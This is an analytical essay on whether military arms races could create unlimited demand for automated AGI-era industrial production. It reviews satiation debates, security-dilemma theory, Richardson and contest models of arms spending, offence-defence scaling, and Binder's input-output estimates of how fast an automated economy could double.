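# Arms races as a source of unlimited demand for automated military production

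## Why demand for arms might have no ceiling

An arms race is a build-up in which two or more rivals each expand their forces in response to the other. Scholars of international politics have mostly studied arms races as a waste of money and a possible cause of war, but some recent writers on artificial intelligence (AI) also see them as a source of demand. If AI becomes able to do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost (the usual meaning of artificial general intelligence, or AGI), it could also operate robots that build more robots and the factories that make them. Physical output would then grow very fast, which some writers call an industrial explosion. The economy's doubling time might be anything from a few months to two years. It is hard to picture households wanting that much output, but states might, because a weapon's value to its owner depends on the weapons its rivals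 own.

### The argument in six steps

No single work appears to state the whole argument. Put together from its parts, it runs like this:

1. Automation removes the limit that human labour sets on production.
2. People want only so much of most goods, so civilian demand eventually falls behind what the machines can make.
3. Arms are different, because a rival's gain cancels one's own and renews the wish for more.
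4. Rival states therefore keep buying.
5. Industry expands to supply them.
6. The build-up changes the risk of war.

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, explained in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, that extra factories and tools lose value when there are fewer workers for each of them. A bakery with ten ovens and one baker gains little from an eleventh oven. Once machines can do the baker's job, the bakery can add bakers along with ovens. Damon Binder (2026) makes the same argument in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of what they reinvest only replaces worn-out equipment, because there would be no workers to staff additional plants.

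The middle steps of the argument come from other authors. The idea that people can have all the goods they want is an old one in economics, and the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell are among those now debating it. The economists Fred Hirsch and Robert Frank developed the idea of goods whose value depends on what other people have. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained why states that want only to be safe may still arm against each other, and how this can make war more likely.

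Shulman comes closest to linking the military and industrial parts of the argument, though only in passing. When an interviewer asked what people would spend their money on in so rich a world, Shulman discussed housing, medicine, safety and government, then said that if military competition were a concern, building the industrial base for it "could account for some significant chunk of industrial activity". This remark is conditional and concerns only part of industry, so it is much weaker than the claim that military demand has no limit or that industry would stall without it.

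Binder argues more firmly that military power rests on industrial capacity. An automated economy, in this account, could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon without needing defence workers. Countries that controlled such machines would probably reinvest most of their output to stay competitive with one another. A country that refused the technology while a rival adopted it would soon face a far larger industrial base. But Binder points out that the machines can make dinner plates as well as artillery shells. The share of output that goes to arms is a political choice, so the argument needs a theory of what states want.

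### Whether civilian demand runs out

Satiation is the point at which more of a good adds almost nothing to its owner's welfare or security. Food is a common example. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that modern economies could grow far more food than they do if they still gave farming its old share of resources. They don't, because people stop wanting more food once they have enough.

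Arms could become important even if satiation is mild, meaning that civilian wants grow more slowly than the machines' capacity to meet them. This does not require the severe satiation in a popular scenario Imas had examined, where AI makes the economy shrink because nobody buys what it produces. Imas told Patel that for this to happen, the owners of capital would have to reach a hard limit on what they want to buy and also decline to invest the rest, which Imas considers improbable.

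Trammell doubts that even this will happen, because machines also bring new kinds of goods. In the conversation with Patel, Trammell imagined a Mongolian of the distant past trying to predict the effects of automation from the goods then available. This person would have predicted that people would soon tire of extra horses, yurts and yogurt and spend everything else on singers. Instead, people found new things to buy, and the share they spend on singers stayed negligible. Trammell's *New Products and Long Term Welfare* gives the theoretical reason. Economists do not normally assume that a consumer restricted to some of the available goods can become as well off as one who can choose from all of them. There is no reason to make an exception when the restricted set is the goods of the past, since extra horses, for example, cannot substitute for antibiotics.

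Computing shows both forces at work. The number of transistors in the world has risen by a factor of trillions, yet Patel cited a finding by the economist Chad Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. Trammell's gloomy version of Moore's law is that the value of a computation halves every 18 months. Then AI gave computation a new use, and an Nvidia H100 chip cost more to rent in 2026 than it had three years earlier. Whether new uses will keep arriving fast enough is an empirical question, and Imas complained that economists lack the consumer demand data to answer it. Trammell's central prediction was that new goods would keep spreading, but he acknowledged that it could turn out wrong.

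Some owners of capital may also never have enough, whatever goods they can buy. Trammell suggested to Patel that people who always want more capital could hold most of the wealth in the long run, because they save more than others. Some would want it in order to shape politics, philosophy or religion, a contest Trammell also called an arms race. Imas replied that the great industrialists of the past mostly wanted admiration, and eventually spent their money on buying things and building libraries. If Trammell is right, private fortunes could create demand without a ceiling even without military competition.

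Binder's objection requires neither new inventions nor unusual tastes. Binder estimates that giving everyone alive the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting goods that cheap production would make newly affordable, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. Three doublings multiply output by eight and four multiply it by sixteen, so ordinary wants could absorb roughly the first three doublings without any military demand. The true figure may be a little higher, because an economy that reinvests half its output in growth leaves a smaller share for consumption than today's does and would have to grow further before everyone lived that well.

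However, the tenfold figure measures what people would like to have, including goods they can't pay for and that markets therefore wouldn't supply. If a few countries own the machines and share little, their own citizens could have all the houses and appliances they want while most of the world remains poor. Civilian demand would then weaken well before the third doubling, and arms would be among the first uses governments considered for the idle capacity.

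### Why a rival's gain renews the wish for more

A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on how much of it others have. Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), using the image of a parade where everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. Frank later used the military arms race as the model for this kind of waste. A country's missiles protect it less when the country next door has more of them, whereas a family's toaster works equally well whatever the neighbours own. Each country therefore spends more on missiles and less on goods like toasters, without either becoming safer.

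Many civilian goods are positional too. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas traces the appeal of artisanal goods to a desire for exclusivity and status. In an experiment that Imas described to Patel, people bid real money for an art print and offered much more for a unique print by a human artist than for one by an AI. When they heard that 500 copies existed, the price of the human print dropped sharply, while the price of the AI print did not change. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell calls goods such as concerts "human-intrinsic" because audiences pay partly for the presence of human performers. Competition for concert seats and original prints is competition for human time, so it adds little to demand for factory output. Arms are unusual because they are positional but machines can make them in any quantity, so rivalry over them directly increases demand for industrial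 production.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives an example of this logic from a British army memorandum of 1903. Britain and Russia were each considering a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel, and Britain would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". The memorandum still recommended building, because Britain would be worse off if only Russia had a railway. Jervis noted that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither side might build.

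This situation is called the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. Jervis contrasts it with life inside a well-ordered country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. The dilemma can arise even when no state is greedy, because states content with what they have cannot guarantee how their successors will behave, and no world government exists to enforce their promises.

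A rival's purchase prompts another purchase, but the purchases don't necessarily go on for ever. Jervis argues that the outcome depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome each pound a defender spends. If 50 pence of defence offsets a pound of new offensive forces, an extra £100 million from one side prompts £50 million from the other, then a reply of £25 million, and so on until the total reaches about £200 million. If each pound takes a full pound to offset, the replies never shrink. So even when the value of arms depends on how they compare with a rival's, both sides can reach a level at which they stop buying, provided that defence costs much less than the offence it offsets and neither government demands a very large margin of safety.

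In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Sebastian Rosato (2026) starts from structural realism, a theory that explains how states behave by the absence of any authority above them. He concludes that great powers are always under the security dilemma and almost always respond by competing for the means to security. If so, cheap defence offers less relief than Jervis expected. This is good support for the claim that rivals keep buying arms, but weaker support for the claim that they buy without limit, because rivals can keep competing while buying at a steady rate.

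Automation could itself make restraint harder. Jervis argued that the security dilemma is less severe when states have pressing needs at home, because building arms would divert resources from those needs. A government that must choose between tanks and hospitals has a reason to settle for fewer tanks. That reason weakens if machines have already built the hospitals. Satiation in civilian goods would therefore leave factories idle and also reduce what a country gives up for each additional weapon.

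Governments might anticipate this build-up and negotiate to limit it. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that each bloc would probably dislike being militarily helpless more than it would enjoy dominating the others, so there could be agreements that all of them prefer to a race. Verification and enforcement would have to be prepared well in advance. Without such agreements, the build-up would directly affect the risk of war. In Jervis's analysis, states have reason to strike first and to react quickly to any increase in the other side's arms when attack is cheaper than defence, but the same spending can leave both sides safer when defence is cheaper. Shulman worries particularly about a state falling a year or two behind, because its rival might then have enough automated equipment to undermine even nuclear deterrence.

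### Three meanings of "insatiable"

People who call the demand for arms insatiable may mean different things. Some may mean that the arms share, the fraction of a state's output spent on its armed forces, keeps rising. Others may mean that the share stays constant while the quantity of arms grows with the economy. Still others may mean only that a state would always want more arms, however many it had.

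If a state spends 3% of its output on arms and its output grows tenfold, it will buy ten times as many arms at the same share, assuming arms prices change at the same rate as other prices. It will buy a hundred times as many if the share rises to 30%, and still more than three times as many if the share falls to 1%. Demand for arms can therefore keep growing without limit even if their share of output falls.

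Military buyers could replace households as the main customers of automated industry only if the share of output going to arms rose. If it stayed at 3%, other buyers would still have to want the remaining 97%, so arms would not explain where most demand comes from. In practice, the share must stop rising before it reaches 100%, because some output is needed to maintain and expand the factories.

The arms share may miss part of the competition, though, because states could also compete in civilian factories, robots and energy supply that could be converted to making arms. Shulman spoke of building an industrial base and Binder of reinvesting to stay competitive, so neither was talking only about finished weapons. If military power follows industrial size, factories become positional goods, and a government may want more of them than its rival has, whatever they produce. National accounts would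 record this spending as ordinary investment. This version of the argument is probably the most defensible, because it doesn't require the arms share to rise or households to run out of wants.

Even unlimited demand for arms would run into limits on supply. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts, while human energy use is on the scale of 10<sup>13</sup> watts. Capturing 5% or 10% of that sunlight would allow one to two thousand times today's energy use before waste heat or a shortage of sites for solar panels limited growth. If output rises in step with energy, it could double ten or eleven times. On Binder's figure, civilian demand could absorb roughly the first three doublings, so the remaining seven or eight on Earth might depend on demand from military rivalry. Further growth would require industry to move into space,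 where Shulman estimates the available energy is about two billion times what reaches Earth.

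## Mathematical models of how much states spend on arms

In Jervis's example of the halving replies, whether two rivals ever stop buying arms depends on how much each new pound of spending by one side leads the other to spend. Formal models define this relationship exactly. Their predictions differ about what happens to arms spending when both states grow much richer, mostly because they make different assumptions about what arms are for.

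### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, published an early version of the best-known arms race model in 1919. If x is the quantity of arms one state has and y is the quantity its rival has, the rate at which x changes over time is

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

The constant k measures how strongly the state reacts to its rival's arms. The burden of cost, measured by a, restrains the state more as its own forces grow. Grievance, g, is the pressure to arm even against a rival that has no weapons, and it is negative if the state is content. The rival follows an equation of the same form, with x and y swapped and its own constants.

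If the two states have the same constants and start with the same arms, then y equals x, the equation becomes dx/dt = (k − a)x + g, and arms stop changing at x = g/(a − k). With k = 0.8, a = 1 and g = 1, both sides settle at 5. At a level of 4, reaction and grievance add 4.2 a year while cost removes 4, so arms rise. At a level of 6, they add 5.8 while cost removes 6, so arms fall.

If a is only 0.7, reaction outweighs cost at every level and the race never settles. Two states that start with no arms would each have about 17 units after ten years and about 190 after thirty. Even a race that settles can do so at a very high level of arms, since the settling point is 10 units when a is 0.9 and 100 when a is 0.81. When the states have different constants, the race settles if the product of their two cost constants exceeds the product of their two reaction constants, so a state that reacts weakly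 can stabilise a race with one that reacts strongly.

Jervis's halving replies are a special case of Richardson's model. If the rival's arms stay fixed at y, a state in the model settles at (k/a)y + g/a, so k/a = 0.5 corresponds to spending 50 pence in reply to each pound. Intriligator (1964), in *Some simple models of arms races*, drew such rules as reaction curves, which show the best stock of weapons for each stock the rival might have. Intriligator also allowed for strategy and for constraints such as a budget, while Richardson's model neglects both. Without a budget constraint, x in Richardson's equations can exceed everything the economy can make.

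Automation might lower a and so turn a race that settles into one that doesn't, though this is only an inference from the meaning of a. If governments judge the cost of arms as a share of national output, a falls in inverse proportion to output, and a rise in output of only 25% would lower a from 1 to 0.8, where the race stops settling. But automation could also change k. A government might react less to a rival's weapons if its own factories could quickly match them, or more if it feared what the rival's factories could make next.

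In Richardson's model, an industrial explosion might outpace even a runaway arms race, leaving arms as a shrinking share of the economy. With k = 0.8 and a = 0.7, arms eventually grow by about 10% a year, so their share of an economy that doubled every year would fall towards zero. Arms would outgrow such an economy only if a fell below about 0.1. Even if cost were no restraint (a = 0), arms would take about ten months to double in the long run, because k limits how fast governments respond.

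The economist Ron Smith notes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that Richardson never specified what the model referred to. Later scholars could therefore apply it in many settings, but nobody can estimate or test it without adding an interpretation. For example, x can grow as long as industry does if it is a number of weapons, but if it is the arms share, it can't pass 100%, and a race that "never settles" ends at or below that limit.

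### Arms as a contest

Richardson's model assumes that states follow a rule of behaviour but doesn't explain why they would. Contest models start from what a state gains by arming. In 1954 Trygve Haavelmo built the first model of the choice between producing goods and seizing them, but other economists took little notice. Gordon Tullock later used a contest formula to study lobbying for government favours, Jack Hirshleifer applied such formulas to armed conflict, and Stergios Skaperdas derived them from axioms.

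Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, give the standard version. Two states each have output Y. They spend G<sub>1</sub> and G<sub>2</sub> of it on arms (G is for "guns"), and the rest forms a joint pool of civilian goods worth 2Y − G<sub>1</sub> − G<sub>2</sub>. They then divide this pool, either by fighting or by bargaining under the threat of a fight, and state 1 can expect to receive the fraction

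p<sub>1</sub> = G<sub>1</sub><sup>m</sup> / (G<sub>1</sub><sup>m</sup> + G<sub>2</sub><sup>m</sup>)

The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage in arms is. A state with twice its rival's arms can expect 59% of the pool if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1 and 80% if m is 2. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) note in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* that economists typically keep m at or below 1, which guarantees that there is a pair of choices that neither state would want to change on its own.

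State 1 wants to make p<sub>1</sub>(2Y − G<sub>1</sub> − G<sub>2</sub>) as large as possible. One more unit of arms increases its fraction of the pool. But the same unit also shrinks the pool, and state 1 would have received the fraction p<sub>1</sub> of what is lost. The best choice is where the gain and the loss are equal:

(∂p<sub>1</sub>/∂G<sub>1</sub>) × (2Y − G<sub>1</sub> − G<sub>2</sub>) = p<sub>1</sub>

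Because the states are identical, they choose the same quantity G and each receives half the pool. At that point one more unit of arms raises a state's fraction by m/(4G), so the condition becomes

m/(4G) × 2(Y − G) = 1/2, which gives G = Y × m/(1 + m)

The arms share is therefore m/(1 + m), which is one half when m is 1 and one third when m is 0.5. Each state ends up with half the pool, as it would if neither had armed, but when m is 1 the pool is half as large. Neither state can avoid this loss by disarming alone, since a state with no weapons loses everything to an armed rival.

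The share of output spent on arms does not depend on output, Y. If both states' output grows tenfold, both buy ten times as many arms, each still gets half the pool, and neither is any safer. Demand for arms therefore has no ceiling, but households' share of output does not shrink. The result also requires machines to improve as much at making weapons as at making everything else. If they became ten times better only at making civilian goods, both states would buy the same quantity of arms as before.

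The contest model also lacks the spiral that Richardson described. Suppose m is 1, each state's output is 100, and each spends 50 on arms. If one state raises its spending to 80, the other's best reply is to cut its own slightly, to about 46, because the pool they compete for has shrunk. Arms spending is high in this model because both states have the same incentive to arm from the start, and a rival's purchase does not by itself make a state want more arms.

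### How the prize and the measure of advantage change the answer

The arms share stays constant because only the ratio of the two forces matters. If both arsenals become ten times larger, the odds don't change. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares this with an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the forces. A lead of 100 tanks then matters as much between armies of 10,000 tanks as between armies of 200.

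For the same two states, the difference form implies that one more unit of arms raises a state's fraction of the pool by c/4, however large the two forces already are. Here c measures how strongly a given lead affects the outcome. The condition for the best choice becomes c/4 × 2(Y − G) = 1/2, so G = Y − 1/c. States with output below 1/c buy no arms. Richer states keep 1/c for civilian use and spend all further output on arms, which comes closest to demand that would absorb whatever the machines could make.

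At the other extreme, the states may be competing for something whose value does not depend on their output, such as an island. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that each state then spends m/4 of the prize's value. If that value stays fixed, a tenfold rise in output does not change the quantity of arms.

The table compares the three versions using m = 1, c = 0.2 and a fixed prize of 20. With these constants, each state spends 5 on arms when its output is 10.

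| What the contest is about | Arms when output is 10 | Arms when output is 100 | Change in arms share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian goods, with success set by the ratio of forces | 5 | 50 | stays at 50% |
| All civilian goods, with success set by the difference in forces | 5 | 95 | rises from 50% to 95% |
| A prize of fixed value, with success set by the ratio of forces | 5 | 5 | falls from 50% to 5% |

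The difference form seems implausible for very large forces, since a hundred extra tanks would hardly matter if each side had a million. The fixed prize fits a quarrel over an island better than a struggle for survival, and even an island could become more valuable if industry needed its minerals or sunlight. The ratio form is a reasonable middle case, though economists favour it partly because it is easy to work with. Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote that they knew of no empirical estimates of any of these functions.

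In the standard version of the model, states with different outputs still buy equal quantities of arms, which Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. If m is 1 and their outputs are 120 and 80, each buys 50, so the richer state spends 42% of its output and the poorer one 63%. Garfinkel and Skaperdas caution that the quantities may differ under more general assumptions about production.

The paradox also weakens when the gap is wide. If one state automated first and had five times its rival's output, the poorer state would spend all its output on arms and the richer one about 29%, yet the richer state would still receive only 59% of the pool. No actual government could put its entire output into weapons, so the direction of the result matters more than the exact figures. A state that falls behind has strong reasons to arm heavily, because it has less to lose from a smaller pool and more to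 gain from a larger share of it.

### What limits arms in Fearon's model

The contest model has a single round and treats all civilian output as a prize. The model in political scientist James Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) allows for more restraint. In it, two states choose in successive periods how much to arm and whether to attack. They can use arms to deter an attack or take territory, and arms also strengthen a state's position in disputes that stop short of war.

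Two such states could save money by competing less over their disputes. But they can disarm only so far before one of them would do better by attacking, a limit that Fearon calls the "war constraint". The constraint depends on what the states spend, because paying for deterrence makes peace less attractive to a state.

For example, a state with an income of 100 that spends 10 on arms has 90 left to enjoy in peace. If it must spend 30, it has only 70 left, and the possible gains of war look better by comparison. Its rival then needs larger forces to deter it, which leaves the rival less to enjoy in peace, and so on. Fearon distinguishes this feedback from the usual security dilemma because it does not depend on doubts about whether the other state wants territory.

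The need to deter therefore sets a lower limit on arms, and cost sets an upper one. Once neither state would gain by attacking, more deterrence has no value. The only remaining reason to arm is to gain leverage in the disputes, and the two states may agree to limit arming for that purpose. If deterrence became so expensive that peace was worth less than war, a state would have reason to fight instead of continuing to buy arms. A correction to Fearon's article adds that when states compete over disputed issues and choose their arms at the same time, a state's arms tend to increase if its rival comes to value territory more.

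Automated industry could affect these bounds. If it creates plenty at home, foreign territory might be less tempting, and states would then tend to arm less. A shortage of sites for solar panels would have the opposite effect. The feedback should also weaken if output grows much faster than arms, since a state that spends 10 of its 1,000 units of output on arms gives up little of the benefit of peace. But a richer rival might offer more to seize.

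*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) extends Fearon's model to examine how the advantage of attackers affects welfare. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because attacks are difficult and small forces are enough to deter them. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then takes heavy spending and any wars are large. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less costly. If the model is right, peacetime demand for arms would be heaviest when offence has a moderate advantage, because states would be likely to fight if the advantage were much larger. Jervis's account suggests that demand would be heaviest when defence is most expensive.

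### How the offence-defence balance changes with scale

The ratio form assumes that the offence-defence balance stays fixed as both sides' forces grow, but a tenfold increase in both could change it. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that growing investment often favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their simplest example is a ground invasion. A border has ten points where the attacker might break through. The defender doesn't know which one the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates its forces, but no more than one unit of force can usefully fit at any point. The attacker also loses two units for every defending unit it overcomes.

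If each side has 1 unit, the defender has 0.1 at each point, and the attacker loses 0.2 in breaking through and gets 0.8 across. If each side has 2 or 3 units, 1.2 get across. At 4 units, only 0.8 get across, and at 5 none do, because every point has enough defenders to stop the largest force that can fit there. The invasion therefore goes from fairly successful to hopeless even though the two sides' forces remain equal.

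Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern in the search for software vulnerabilities. With little effort on either side, attackers find flaws that defenders have missed. With enough effort, defenders find nearly all of them. In both cases the attacker first exploits gaps and the defender then fills them, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call defensive saturation. They identify four conditions that together are sufficient for the pattern:

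- A fully defended point is almost impossible to attack successfully.
- The defender can fully defend every point if it spends enough.
- At lower levels of spending, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

Missile attacks on a ship probably violate the second condition. Suppose each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that isn't intercepted hits the ship. If the defender fires one interceptor per missile, on average 50 of 100 missiles get through, or 500 of 1,000. To limit the expected hits to five, the defender needs about 430 interceptors against 100 missiles and about 7,600 against 1,000. The defender therefore has to buy more interceptors per missile as the attack grows. Even an unlimited supply might not solve this, since the interceptors would get in each other's way and destroy one another.

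Drone swarms matter most for automated production, because factories could make cheap drones in enormous numbers. Defending drones might be able to hover around a target, coordinate closely and deal with several attackers in succession, so they could fill the airspace, which interceptor missiles can't do. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is plausible but far from certain. They expect larger swarms to help attackers first, and to help defenders later only if defending drones could saturate the space around a target.

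Saturation gives rivals a reason to stop spending that the contest model lacks. Once a border is full, adding attackers or defenders there achieves nothing, much as a nuclear power may run out of worthwhile targets. But the saturation point depends on how much there is to defend. An automated economy would also build more factories, solar farms and satellites, and if these multiplied as fast as the drones guarding them, the defence might never reach that point. A state facing a saturated border could also spend further money on attacking by sea or in orbit. Garfinkel and Dafoe draw no firm conclusion about arms races, because scholars still dispute whether an advantage for offence makes them worse.

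### Where the assumptions break down

Actual military spending is far below the contest model's result of one half of output. Skaperdas and Vaidya put world military expenditure at about 2.3% of world output in 2023. National figures rarely fall below 1%, and Saudi Arabia's is around 7%. Official totals leave out some costs, such as intelligence and the long-term care of veterans, but no plausible correction would bring the totals near one half.

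The better explanation for an arms share of 2.3% is that a rival could seize only a small part of a state's output. If that part is a fraction s and m is 1, the same derivation gives an arms share of s/2, so states would spend 2.3% if they thought about 4.6% of their output was at stake. The other explanation is that all output is at stake but m is very low, about 0.024. A state with twice its rival's forces could then expect only 50.4% of the pool, which nobody planning a war would believe. Spending figures alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Experiments in which volunteers compete for money show how people respond to the incentives, but they don't measure m or s between states.

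Mathematical models of arms spending are better at identifying what makes spending grow or level off than at predicting how much states will spend. They can show that arms take a constant share of output if only relative forces matter and the stakes grow with output, or that arms stop growing if the stakes are fixed. But no one has measured the models' constants for present economies, let alone for automated ones that do not yet exist, so the models cannot predict whether automated economies would spend 2% or 40% of their output on arms.

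The arms share also depends on the number of rivals. If n identical states all compete for one pool and m is 1, the share is (n − 1)/n, which is one half with two states, two thirds with three and nine tenths with ten. The world has far more than ten states but spends a far smaller share on arms, partly because most states are not rivals and many are allies. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that conflict tends to be less severe when the parties form groups than when each fights all the others, even when group members quarrel over how to divide what they win.

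These models also treat each state as a single decision-maker, whereas actual budgets result from bargaining among ministries, armed services, manufacturers and voters. An arms industry with idle robots might lobby for orders that no rival's behaviour justified. Voters who wanted lower taxes might reject spending that would be optimal in the model. The models' results are therefore unreliable forecasts of what governments would do, even if the constants were known.

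The contest model also assumes that each state knows what the other can produce, which would be harder to judge if the same factories could make tractors one month and drones the next. Richardson's equations leave out this convertible capacity, since x and y respond only to arms that already exist. A government that also reacted to its rival's factories would start arming earlier, and a rival with few weapons but a great deal of industry could not reassure it.

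Finally, states in these models use power only to deter others, or to seize or bargain over what others have. Actual states can also use their wealth to attract allies, buy what they want through trade, or invest in growth and postpone arming until they are richer. Each alternative gives them a reason to spend less on arms now. Automation could make some of these alternatives more attractive, but it could also raise the stakes of conflict. If an invader could run captured factories without the cooperation of local workers, it could seize a larger fraction of output. An increase in s from 4.6% to 20% would raise the arms share from 2.3% to 10%.

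## Estimates of how fast automated industry could grow

If states spend a constant share of output on arms, the growth rate of industry determines how fast their arsenals grow. It also determines how far a state falls behind if it automates later than its rival. A two-year delay leaves a state slightly behind if output doubles every thirty years, but far behind if it doubles every year. Nobody has seen a fully automated economy, so researchers have estimated its doubling time from what present factories produce, what robots cost and how fast manufacturers have expanded in the past.

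### The fastest growth an economy can sustain

The most detailed estimate uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. Binder recounts that military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

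The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Suppose an economy has only steel mills and machine works, and both use the same kind of self-operating machine. Each machine can make either 4 tonnes of steel a year in a mill or 2 new machines a year in the works. Each new machine takes 4 tonnes of steel.

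An economy with 300 machines should put 200 of them in the mills and 100 in the works. The mills then make 800 tonnes of steel in a year, exactly enough for the works to build 200 machines. If 20 old machines wear out, the stock grows by 180, or 60% a year. If new machines start work at once instead of the next year, growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by 0.6, or about 14 months.

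Growth depends as much on how the machines are divided between industries as on the machines themselves. With 150 machines in each industry, the mills would make only 600 tonnes of steel, enough for 150 new machines. Half the works would be idle, and the stock of machines would grow by 130, or 43%, until the economy had built more mills. Consumption also slows growth. If households took 90 of the new machines each year as appliances, growth would fall from 60% to 30%. It would fall just as far if the government used the same resources to build tanks, because tanks make neither steel nor machines.

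For hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping becomes an equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry, Ax is the materials they use up, Dx is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and gBx is the new equipment they need to grow at the rate g. Only one value of g, the von Neumann rate, allows every industry's output to be positive. The solution also gives the mix of industries that achieves this rate.

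### Binder's figures for the United States

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder solved this equation using 2017 US data for 398 industries. If labour were free and plants kept their present hours, the economy could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years. The calculation assumes full automation but no other new technology.

Robots and computers cost something to build, so labour would not be quite free. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body, working around the clock, replaces about four full-time workers, and that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers. The server figure depends on an estimate of how much computing matches a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. Binder then adds the costs of poorer ores and a new energy supply, the delay before new plants start work,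 and household consumption. The table gives the annual growth rate after each addition, with the doubling time in brackets.

| Costs included | Present plant hours | Wartime hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 1.38 (0.5 years) |
| Robots and computing added | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 1.26 (0.6 years) |
| Dearer mining and energy added | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) | 1.20 (0.6 years) |
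| Construction lags added | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (0.7 years) |
| Household consumption added | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

"Wartime hours" means plants run day and night but still stop for maintenance. Binder expects a robot economy to operate between this level and the theoretical maximum in the last column. The figures include Binder's revision of 9 May 2026, which made the assumptions about robots and computing more realistic and moderately lowered the growth rates.

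The result depends on what robots and computers cost. If both cost ten times as much, the growth rate at wartime hours falls by about two fifths, from 0.79 to 0.46, before the later additions. This fall is not negligible, although Binder wrote in a later article that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth. At the lower rate, the economy would still double in a year and a half.

Energy is probably a weaker point. Binder estimates that the world has too little oil to build five times today's stock of buildings and equipment, and burning enough coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. A grid powered only by solar panels with four hours of battery storage, at the costs projected for 2030, would reduce the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45 before accounting for construction lags. Nuclear power would reduce it to 0.50. Both are well below the table's figure of 0.70, which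 accounts for more expensive mining and energy together. A reader of the same work, posted elsewhere as *AI Industrial Takeoff*, objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. A doubling time of nearly two years therefore seems more realistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels, even before accounting for household consumption.

Construction lags matter less than total building times suggest. A factory that takes six months to build ties up its first materials for six months and its last for almost no time, so the average wait is about three months. The table uses average waits of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. If those waits were two years and six months, the rate at wartime hours would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, before the allowance for mining and energy.

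In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with about 1% in the US today, and construction nearly 20%, compared with 5%. Robots would account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%. Growth would depend mostly on making metal, machines and buildings, so cheaper robots alone would not speed it up much.

A race between great powers also depends on how their growth rates compare. Using coarser data for 18 rich countries, Binder found rates mostly between 0.39 for Germany and 0.68 for France, with the United States at 0.54. The figures for Britain and Ireland were higher but unreliable. Binder could not find reliable data for China but expects a somewhat faster rate there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment.

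### Getting there from today's economy

An economy can't grow at the von Neumann rate until it has the right mix of industries. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder starts with a simple case in which investors put a fraction f of national output, Y, into an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Its capital, K, then grows according to

dK/dt = gK + fY

If K starts at zero, it reaches (fY/g)(e<sup>gt</sup> − 1) after t years. Exponential growth soon matters much more than the initial investment. If investors contribute 13% of output, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they contribute only 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve years. A fairly small programme could therefore grow into a large industrial base, although a rival that invested more at the start would be far ahead by the time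 it did.

Binder's fuller model follows 71 industries and keeps household consumption from falling below today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States now makes far less of them than rapid growth requires. Energy output takes longest to double, since power stations need a lot of equipment and most of the energy they produce is already in use. If half of output goes to investment and new capital takes six months to start work, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. With 30% invested and a one-year lag, the first doubling takes nearly seven years.

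A government in an arms race could not shorten these first years much by spending more. Once about 70% of output goes to investment, a higher share makes no difference, because the industries that make machines and materials can't expand any faster. Tearing down existing buildings and equipment for reuse saves a few months at most. Energy output takes 2.4 years to double even with no construction lags, plants running at wartime hours, and consumption held at today's level.

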